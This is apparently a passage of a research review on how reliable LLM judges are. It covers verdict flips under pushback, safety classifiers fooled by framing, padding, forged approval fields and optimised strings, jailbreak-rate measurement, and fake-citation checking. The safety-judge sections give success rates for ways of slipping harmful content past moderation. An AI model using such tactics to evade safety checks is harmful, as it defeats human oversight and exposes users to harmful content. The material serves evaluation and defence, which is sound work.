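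The researchers varied the length limit for both answers from 30 to 300 words. Most of the models had their lowest confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR) at 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, the pattern differed between models.

The design can't show how much of the error was due to persuasion, because the false answer was always forceful and the true one always neutral. A judge that didn't know the answer would make mistakes even if both were neutral. A better test would also include debates in which both answers are neutral, both are forceful, or only the true one is forceful.

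### Challenging a verdict

An author can challenge a verdict only if the judge accepts replies, as it might in an appeals process or a debate between models. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested the effect of such challenges on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 100 pairs of answers. After each verdict, they repeated the question, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the judge. They challenged it by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or giving reasons for preferring one answer.

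Only 1% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed after a neutral request. When the challenge supported the answer the judge had rejected, 49% changed. Appeals to authority were the most effective of these challenges, changing 74% of verdicts. The judges' reported confidence did not show how easily their verdicts could be changed, since it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100, averaging 89 before the challenges and 82 after.

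The researchers then ran an audit in which they chose which answer to support regardless of the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges agreed with that verdict. Overall, 19.4% of verdicts changed, and 31.7% changed after an appeal to authority. We would expect a lower rate when many challenges support the existing verdict. Surprisingly, the judges chose the supported answer slightly less often after a challenge (49.4%) than after a neutral request (51.3%). This works out to about 9% of all verdicts moving towards the supported answer and 11% moving away from it.

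The judges therefore often abandoned a verdict that the message supported. Perhaps they took any challenge as a sign that they were wrong, whichever answer it named. The figures also imply that when a challenge in the audit opposed the verdict, it succeeded only about 18% of the time, compared with 49% in the main test. The paper doesn't explain this gap, so the exact rates are uncertain, but authority had the strongest effect in both tests.

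Dutta and Moharir summarise their results in an Evaluation Robustness Score:

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS)

PS is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. DS is the increase in verdicts for the supported answer compared with a neutral request, with negative values counted as zero. In the main test, every changed verdict moved to the supported answer, so PS and DS were both 0.49 and ERS was 0.51. In the audit, PS was 0.194 and DS was zero, so ERS was 0.903.

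The difference between the two scores doesn't show that the judges became more robust, because the main test counts each changed verdict twice and the audit counts it at half weight. A judge that changed every verdict in the audit could still score 0.5 if the changes went equally in both directions. The score also counts a corrected mistake as a failure and gives a perfect 1 to a judge that never changes a verdict.

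Further challenges didn't always change more verdicts. In a sequence of three, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after first an expression of doubt, 39% after then an appeal to authority and 19% after finally an argument from evidence. The outcome can therefore depend on when the conversation stops. Challenges also overturned a larger share of verdicts when the two judges had initially disagreed (75%) than when they had agreed (43%), though they disagreed on only 17 pairs.

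When a verdict changed, the judge usually gave new reasons. The average overlap between the old and new explanations was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judge made up reasons to fit its new verdict. But a judge that had found a real mistake would also need new reasons to argue for the other answer. The paper doesn't report the overlap between explanations when a verdict stayed the same, so there is nothing to compare 0.23 with. A better check is whether the new explanation names a real, specific error in the old one.

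### Correction and capitulation

A judge should change its verdict when given a good reason. A flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a challenge, counts both corrections, where the judge drops a wrong verdict for a sound reason, and capitulations, where it gives up a right one under pressure. In Dutta and Moharir's main test, challenges changed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed. About 68% of the original verdicts agreed, so most of the changes (64%) moved a verdict away from human preferences.

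*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) separated the two kinds of change more carefully. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then received a different answer from another model. The researchers chose questions so that the original answer was right about half the time and the challenger's answer was right the rest of the time. The table shows how often the models adopted the challenger's answer, averaged over all eight.

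| Form of the challenge | Left a right answer | Left a wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Follow-up with only the answer, formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| Follow-up that casually questions the answer and offers another | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
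| Follow-up that casually asserts the other answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

The casual assertion persuaded the models most often, even though it gave no reason. It led them to correct nearly every wrong answer, but also to abandon three-quarters of the right ones. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini distinguished right answers from wrong ones best when they saw both answers side by side. GPT-4.1, for example, gave up 13.4% of its right answers in this format and 23.5% when the same argument came as a follow-up.

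In the formal follow-ups, adding full reasoning to a bare answer raised the rate at which models changed their answers by about 35 points when the challenger was right and 29 points when it was wrong. Most of this effect therefore came from having an argument at all, and only about 6 points came from the argument being for the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because models may also hold their wrong answers less firmly.

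Kim and Khashabi call the difference in the last column the correction rate and treat it as the net gain in accuracy. The actual gain also depends on how often the judge was right at the start:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × W − a × R

Here a is the initial accuracy, W is the share of wrong verdicts that the challenge corrects, and R is the share of right verdicts that it overturns. With a = 50%, the side-by-side format gains about 12 points, which is half of W − R. With a = 80% and the same W and R, it loses about 14 points. The break-even point is a = W/(W + R), or 64%. A judge that is usually right can therefore become less accurate by reconsidering its verdicts, even if W is greater than R. W and R will differ on other questions, so a tester needs to measure them on the judge's own task.

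A test of appeals should include right and wrong first verdicts. Testers should challenge wrong verdicts with a sound argument that identifies the mistake, and right verdicts with a plausible but flawed argument of similar length and tone. They should also try two other responses on both kinds of verdict: an empty challenge, such as an unsupported claim that an expert disagrees, and a neutral request to look again. For instance, if a judge has accepted the claim that bats are blind, a sound challenge would point to evidence that bats can see.

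People who know the subject should confirm which challenges are sound before the test begins. The tester can then compare how often the judge corrects wrong verdicts after sound challenges and after empty ones. If the two rates are similar, the judge is responding to pressure rather than reasons. To measure capitulation, the tester can take the rate at which the judge abandons correct verdicts after a challenge and subtract the rate after a neutral request.

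## Testing judges that decide whether content is harmful

Few studies have directly tested whether a citation can sway a safety judge. In the clearest test, adding an invented source to responses either had no effect on the judges' verdicts or made them less favorable. Most of the published evidence concerns related cues, such as a token apology, a claimed educational purpose or a forged result from an earlier check, and judges have done much worse with these.

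### Why harm differs from correctness

A good source can help show that a claim is true, but it doesn't make harmful content safer. Suppose a school forum bans insults, and a student calls a classmate a "cream-faced loon". The post is still an insult even if the student correctly cites *Macbeth* as the source of the phrase.

A citation matters only if the policy makes context relevant. If the forum lets students quote literature, the same phrase is fine in an essay about the play, and the reference helps show that it is a quotation. It then matters whether the reference is genuine, because a student could invent an insult and attribute it to Shakespeare. Sources also matter under a policy against misinformation, because a post's truth partly determines whether it breaks the policy.

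A tester therefore has to read the policy before labelling matched pairs. If sources don't matter under the policy, the correct verdict is the same whether the reference is real, invented or absent. If context matters, adding a reference may change the correct verdict, so people need to label the edited version separately.

### An apology and an invented source

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models, all now old, using 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. The judge had to pick the safer response or declare a tie.

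In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy of itself that had a cue added, so the right answer was always a tie. In the other, the two responses came from different models. The researchers added the cue to all of one model's responses and measured the change in that model's win rate. They showed the judge every pair in both orders. The figures in the table are in percentage points, and a positive figure means the cue helped.

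| Judge | Apology, same response | Apology, different models | Invented source, same response | Invented source, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −10 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −4 | −7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −7 | −5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −16 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | −19 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
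| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −9 | −5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 98%, comes from GPT-4 Turbo comparing a response with a copy that differed only by an apology. A judge that always used the apology as a tie-breaker would score 100% on this test, even if the apology could never outweigh a real difference in safety. The 15-point shift in comparisons between different models better reflects the effect in practice. A shift of that size could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, although swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, moving one judge's win rates by 29 points.

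The invented source never raised the win rate by more than 2 points. When the responses came from different models, it lowered the win rate by at least 3 points with seven of the judges. A tester who looked only for increases would have missed this drop.

However, this was a weak imitation of a decoy citation because every response got the same source, whatever its topic. In the paper's example, a general page about online safety appears as the source for claims about chemtrails, along with a vague appeal to academic research. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave the reason for the penalty open, but judges may have marked the response down because the source was obviously out of place. An attacker could easily choose a more suitable one. The figures also combine five kinds of harm, though a source is most likely to matter for misinformation.

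The larger judges in the study agreed with human annotators more often than the smaller ones, but they weren't consistently more robust. This is a reason not to use agreement with people as the only check on a judge. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by detecting apologies.

### Rewriting harmful responses in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmful content would get past four safety judges, which are models trained specifically to detect harm. A judge's preference between two responses doesn't show this. The researchers had a language model rewrite 50 harmful responses and 50 safe ones, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story.

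The researchers had the new versions labelled by hand without reference to the old labels, and the new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of responses in each style. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each judge missed. For the last column, the researchers left the response unchanged and added long passages of harmless text before and after it.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story | Harmless text added |
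|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 |

Storytelling made the HarmBench classifier miss 18 of the 50 harmful responses, up from 6. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance (p ≥ 0.06, McNemar's test). The three judges that missed more harm in stories also flagged fewer of the safe responses, so the style seems to have made them more lenient in general. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

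WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, at 93%, but the added text made it miss every harmful one. The same text did not affect the HarmBench classifier, but it missed 94% of the harmful responses when the researchers appended a much longer passage of about 8,000 characters. A judge may therefore pass a test that uses only short additions and still fail on longer ones.

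### General-purpose judges and dedicated classifiers

Developers can judge whether content is harmful with a classifier trained to detect harm or with a general-purpose model given an instruction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the two in June 2026 on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. About 270 of the responses were harmful.

Gao took the harmful responses that each judge had caught and surrounded them with one of four harmless framings: a token refusal, pleasantries, an educational purpose or a fictional setting. The harmful text stayed the same. The last three columns give the attack success rate, which here is the share of caught responses that the judge then let through.

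| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Any of the four framings | Token refusal | Pleasantries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 57.1% | 38.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.8% |

The general-purpose judges did far worse, but two of them caught few harmful responses even without an attack. Qwen2.5 3B caught only 16 and missed about 250, so its 100% figure covers just those 16. Qwen2.5 7B caught 47. Gao didn't tune the instruction, which may partly explain these low counts.

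The pleasantries can serve as a neutral control, since they are unrelated to safety. Adding them got 18% of the caught responses past Phi-3.5-mini, compared with 39% for the token refusal, so nearly half of the refusal's effect may come from adding any text at all. The comparison is rough because the pleasantries were longer than the refusal and appeared on both sides of the response.

A search that tried combinations of ready-made framings on the dedicated classifier succeeded on 1 of 15 responses (6.7%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 30%), which is the paper's upper figure for such attacks. An optimised attack used the classifier's published weights to search for a short string that would change the verdict, and it succeeded on 21 of 30 responses (70%, with an interval from 54% to 86%). A judge that resists ordinary wording may still fail against an attacker who can calculate which text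 will change its verdict.

Two annotators then checked 80 of the responses that had passed as harmless. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of the disputed cases, the token refusal had also misled one of the annotators.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested a larger range of judges in *Style Over Substance* (September 2026) and found that resistance to framing doesn't depend simply on whether a judge is a dedicated classifier or a general-purpose model. They added fixed framings to 300 harmful responses and measured how often each judge changed its verdict even though the harmful content stayed the same. The table gives attack success rates for the two most effective framings, a token refusal and a claim that the material was for a university course.

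| Judge | Type | Token refusal | Claimed course | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | General | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | General | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | General | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Dedicated | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Three of the four general-purpose judges changed no more verdicts than noise would explain, but one of the two dedicated judges was clearly vulnerable. With a shorter instruction to grade only the harmful content, the token refusal's success rate on GPT-4o mini fell to 1.7%. Gao's models were much smaller than most of these judges, so size may explain some of the difference between the studies, though neither study tested this.

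The claimed course is the framing most like a decoy citation, because it borrows an institution's credibility but gives the judge nothing to check. Llama Guard 4's errors were also very stable. On 11.9% of harmful responses, it gave the wrong verdict in all three repeats, so running it again would not have helped. The errors were most common for privacy and disinformation, at about a third of the responses in each category, and malware had none. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

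They also split the framings into ones that only changed the tone and ones that added a claim. The added claims misled the two vulnerable judges about three times as often, but still only about 5% to 6% of the time on average. Some additions made judges stricter. A moralising note at the end led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful responses it had originally missed.

Human reviewers checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. In the other 10, the dataset had wrongly labelled the response as a refusal, which made a correct verdict look like a successful attack.

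### Claimed authority and forged verdicts

An attacker can also claim that someone has already approved the content. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems on the same manipulated inputs in October 2026. Its main subject was Jev, a judge sold by TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer to questions a developer defines in advance, and it writes no text. The other systems were five general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, and two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

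Li and colleagues divide safety tasks into two kinds. In a rule-based task, the verdict depends on whether the text matches an item on a list, such as a type of harmful request. In a judgment-based task, no single feature determines the verdict. They class phishing detection as judgment-based because the judge has to weigh an email's sender, links, urgency and tone together.

Jev accepts structured data, so an attacker can add fields that look like part of the system's own records. On input moderation, which is rule-based, the researchers tried eight such forgeries, and none got a harmful request past Jev. The same forgeries got up to 9% of requests past the general-purpose judges. That is close to noise, since these judges changed 5% to 9% of their decisions when given the same input again.

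Jev flagged 62 of 100 phishing emails before any attack. A forged moderation result got 19% of those through, a forged result from an earlier service got 24%, and the two together got 29%. Fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% through. Jev's decisions on these emails never changed when the test was repeated, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

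Li and colleagues conclude that a forged field works when it contains a verdict on the content, but not when it contains only a claim of authority. The evidence is good for the strongest forgeries, which succeeded on 12 or more emails. Two weaker ones, a passed spam check and a low threat rating, succeeded on only about six and eight, compared with two or three for the claims of authority, so those differences could be due to chance. A forged verdict also succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time when the researchers nested it inside one to three layers of other fields.

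A decoy citation resembles a claim of authority more than a forged verdict, because it includes no statement that anyone has checked the content for harm. If the pattern holds for other judges, a test limited to citations will underestimate what an attacker can do. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a separate study of judges that can use tools, a hedged remark with no claim to authority still changed about 10% of correct verdicts, which suggests that even weak hints can matter. That study wasn't specifically about harm.

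The explanation based on rules and judgment is plausible but has little evidence. Li and colleagues tried the forgeries on only one task of each kind, with a single collection of emails. A request passed moderation only if it scored below 35% on all four questions about types of harm, while an email passed if a single probability of phishing was below 50%. Jev may have resisted the forgeries on moderation partly because they had more answers to change. Real emails also often carry the results of earlier spam checks, so a forged result may look less suspicious in an email. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions and the same threshold for both tasks.

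Jev wasn't unusually weak on phishing. The combined forgery got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% past the three GLM models. The largest effect was on Llama Guard 3, which missed 62% of the phishing it had previously flagged after a statement was added that the email was a training example. The same statement had no effect on Jev. A similar statement made Prompt Guard 2 flag more attacks in a different task, so the researchers suggest that a classifier's reaction depends on what it learned to recognise.

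In one moderation test, an added sentence got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. However, the sentence limited each request to a general explanation of why people do the harmful thing. That is a different and milder request, so the original and edited versions don't form a valid matched pair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that letting the edited version through isn't necessarily a mistake.

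Jev resisted the attacks, but it also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose judges. A test that used only harmful requests would not have shown this difference.

### How judge errors change reported safety scores

Researchers use safety judges to measure how often jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Papers usually report the share of attempts that the judge marks as producing a harmful response. They often call this the attack success rate, but "jailbreak success rate" is less confusing because the attack is on the model that answers, not the judge.

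The reported rate depends on both of the judge's possible errors:

Reported rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Let h be the true share of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. Gao's results for the HarmBench classifier give s = 97.4% and f ≈ 16%. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The table applies this method to Gao's data and to an invented set with a much lower h, assuming the same s and f.

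| | Gao's data | Invented set |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful responses | 45% | 5% |
| Reported rate | 53% | 20% |
| Judge's precision | 83.5% | 24% |
| Reported rate × 83.5% | 44% | 17% |
| Reported rate × actual precision | 44% | 5% |

When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the judge is fairly accurate. Precision from one dataset then gives a badly wrong correction on another, so Gao is right to ask for a labelled sample of the same data. The correction also leaves out harm that the judge misses, which a tester could account for by dividing the result by s, the share of harmful cases the judge catches.

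*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) covered four models and five ways of prompting them, including direct requests. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 were, a precision of 22%. (The paper's text gives the harmful share as 78%, but its counts show that the percentages are swapped.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses, and the judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

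In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals, so the near-chance result doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary use. For the same reason, the paper can't show how much harm the first judge missed. One of the four judges, Llama Guard 3, did far better in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. All five of its errors counted a safe response as a successful jailbreak.

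False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With 100 attempts, that chance is 63%, even if the model never produces anything harmful. One such attack in the study, Best-of-N, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for precision.

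The study recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting a success. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged response is probably a false alarm, but if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful would be about 92%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that misreads one response to a request may misread the others in the same way. It would be safer to have a person check the flagged responses.

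Presentation can also lower the reported rate of harmful responses. Phi-3.5-mini caught about 175 of the 270 harmful responses in Gao's data, or 65%. If every response had begun with a token refusal, it would have caught about 107, or 40%, assuming that the refusal didn't help it catch any others. A model that habitually apologised before complying would therefore look safer than one that complied without apologising.

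Even without any manipulation, the choice of judge can change a jailbreak's measured success rate by as much as the differences that papers report. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on 1,040 responses from two models. People found that the jailbreak had worked on 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate also depended on the cutoff, falling from 4.6% if a score of 3 counted as harmful to 1.3% if only a 5 did.

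The overall rate can also hide large errors. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones. Because these errors largely offset each other, it reported 58 successes, or 5.6%, which is fairly close to the true 4.6%.

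## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the claim

Looking up a reference in a database can show that a source doesn't exist, but not whether a real source supports the claim. Nagel's paper on bat consciousness, for example, passes an existence check even when an answer cites it as proof that bats are blind. An attacker who knows that a judge checks only existence can cite real sources that don't support the claim.

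Models are unreliable at checking whether a source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested them on legal citations. When the cited authority covered the right topic but made a different point, frontier models accepted the citation 40% to 63% of the time.

### The seven steps

A full check has seven steps, and each can introduce errors as well as catch them.

| Step | What it catches | What can go wrong |
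|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the reference | Missing details, such as a title with no author | A garbled title makes a sound source look fake |
| 2. Resolve the identifier | Identifiers that lead nowhere or to another work | One mistyped digit makes a real source look fake |
| 3. Match author, title, year and venue | Invented works | Strict matching rejects real works, and loose matching links fakes to similar real ones |
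| 4. Retrieve the text | Records with no work behind them | The checker gets the wrong edition or only an abstract |
| 5. Find the relevant passage | Sources that never discuss the claim | The search misses a passage that uses different words |
| 6. Decide whether the passage supports the claim | Irrelevant and misdescribed sources | The checker makes a wrong decision |
| 7. Give the judge the finding, not the bare citation | Unearned trust in a reference | The judge treats an incomplete search as a complete one |

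Stopping at step 2 is a common shortcut. According to *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* by aarontay, journals' automated tools typically check a reference's format and whether its identifier works. A fake reference with no identifier passes both checks.

### Matching a reference to a record

Honest authors get details wrong, so a checker needs a rule for separating mistakes from inventions. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) uses a lenient rule. Its checkers search by any identifier or venue details given, then by title if necessary, and call a citation invented only if they find no such work or if at least two key attributes differ from the closest match. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a wrong year or venue as a simple error, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. The lenient rule could accept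 such a citation, since only the authors are wrong.

Programs usually turn the comparison into a score. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used this one:

score = 100 × (0.6T + 0.2A + 0.2Y)

T is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. A is the overlap in authors' surnames, and Y is the agreement in year. The score does not include the venue. A score of 80 or more counts as confirmed and 65 to 79 as probable.

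This formula can fail to confirm real citations and can confirm false ones. If an author cites a real paper correctly except for leaving out six words of a twelve-word title, T is 0.5 and the score is 70, which is too low for confirmation. A citation with a real title and year but entirely false authors scores 80 and is confirmed.

Web searches have a different weakness, because they can find copies of a fake reference in other authors' work. aarontay describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, which creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. A checker should therefore accept only a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page or a library catalogue entry. *LLM hallucinations in the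 wild* (2026), a large study of unmatched references, used a looser rule that also accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently. That rule accepts real works that are missing from the databases, but it also accepts fake ones that several papers have copied.

### How often models invent references

Naser's audit covered 69,557 references that ten models produced on structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. A program searched three scholarly databases for each one. The table shows the percentage of references without a match at each cutoff.

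| Model | Cutoff of 80 | Cutoff of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

Naser's headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% uses the stricter cutoff and probably overstates how many references the models invented. Another model with web search checked 75 references from each band. It found that all 75 confirmed references were real, as were 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those scoring below 65. If these shares hold for the whole set, about 17% of the references were invented, compared with 42% at the stricter cutoff. The 17% could be too low, since a web search can appear to confirm a fake reference.

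The totals also seem to combine two tasks, recalling papers from memory and choosing them from a list. At the strict cutoff, 55.0% of references had no match when the prompt asked for foundational papers and 74.1% when it asked for recent ones. Both figures are above the overall 42%, presumably because the total includes prompts that supplied a list. Models working from memory may therefore invent references more often than the table's totals indicate. But all ten models were small or mid-sized and had no search, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems that look sources up.

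Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because 3,030 control prompts produced none. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so they can't show what a model does when it is free to choose whether to cite.

The audit also tested whether agreement between models could help detect fakes without a database. Of the references produced by at least three models, 95.6% had a match, compared with 16.5% of those produced by only one. This check is useful for someone collecting references from models, but less useful for judging a reference that an author supplies, because an obscure real paper would fail it.

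Naser also trained a classifier on the text of the references alone. It ranked a matched reference above an unmatched one 87.6% of the time, or 83.4% on average for models it hadn't seen in training (chance is 50%). One of its main clues was a short author list, which an attacker can easily lengthen. Its training labels came from the strict cutoff, so many of the "fakes" it learned from were probably real.

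Letting a judge look up references may not work either. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with search enabled assessed 100 references, half of them valid. They averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

### False alarms add up

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33.

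| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools wrongly flagged 28% to 75% of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr blame poor extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records, among other things. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but the false alarm rates are clearly high.

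Even a much better checker causes trouble when a text has many references. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of sound references and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes all ten references in a sound text is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound references, a text with 40 sound references has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. At HalluCiteChecker's rate of 28%, the chance is 96% with only ten references. To keep the chance at 5% for a ten-reference text, the checker could flag only about 0.5% of sound references.

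Errors often aren't independent, because a badly formatted PDF or a gap in a database can affect many references in the same text. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer texts, but the average is still one for every 20 sound references.

A 5% error rate is realistic for automatic matching. The first matching stage in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* left 4.9% of references unmatched, and removing strings that weren't academic references cut this to 2.33%. The unmatched rate was stable up to late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, and the study treats the earlier, stable rate as its error rate. A tester can estimate a checker's error rate the same way, by running it on older texts. The rate could be higher for recent references, because databases may cover new papers less well.

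Rejecting every text with a flagged reference would therefore reject many honest texts. It is better to have a person check each flagged reference and, until then, to ignore that reference and judge the rest of the text normally.

A second automatic check can also clear false alarms. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, database matching agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent sources from those missing from its databases. A model with web search then re-examined only the 31,980 references that database matching had failed to verify. The study reports that skipping the accepted references failed on its data, so a sample of those needs checking too.

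### Deciding whether the source supports the claim

Once the checker has the text, it has to find the right passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,375 questions about research papers. Keyword search ranked the correct passage first 69% of the time, and the best language model did so 76% of the time. On the quarter of questions whose answers shared the fewest words with the passage, these figures fell to 30% and 53%. Checking only the opening of a long passage made several times as many citations look unsupported.

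A July 2026 study mainly examined whether cited sources support the claims they are cited for. Five verifiers (programs that decide whether a passage supports a claim) checked the same set of cited answers from research agents, which are systems that search papers and write up the results. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mainly on the verifier.

Goo and colleagues then compared the verifiers with human labels on 208 pairs of claims and passages.

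| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

The strict verifiers rejected most of the good citations along with the bad, so much of the 18% is probably false alarms. Two papers that report different rates of unsupported citations may differ only in their choice of verifier.

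The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. The published percentages correspond to 13 flags by AttrScore, 20 by GPT-4o and 53 by DeBERTa among 300 cited sentences. AttrScore and DeBERTa shared only 9 flags. The study's measure of agreement on flags is twice the number shared divided by the two verifiers' combined total, which gives 18/66, or 0.27, for this pair. The other two pairs each scored 0.30. Agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96.

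Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. DeBERTa flagged four times as many sentences as AttrScore, so their agreement couldn't have been above 0.39. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of sentences and had only 5 in common, which strictness can't explain.

Goo and colleagues' solution is to set the cutoff from human-labelled examples. The verifier scores n citations that people have labelled unsupported, and the tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the cutoff is the score in position

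k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 examples and a 90% target, k is 180, so the checker flags every citation that scores no higher than the 180th example. A new unsupported citation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to land in any of the 200 possible positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee fails if the new citations are harder than the labelled examples. The study's examples paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper. A cutoff set to catch 90% of these caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Raising the cutoff enough to catch 90% of the harder cases would have flagged about 46% of the agents' citations. Misdescribed sources are usually on topic, so a test for decoy citations should include many of these harder cases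 among its labelled examples. Goo and colleagues recommend at least 200 labelled citations from the system under test.

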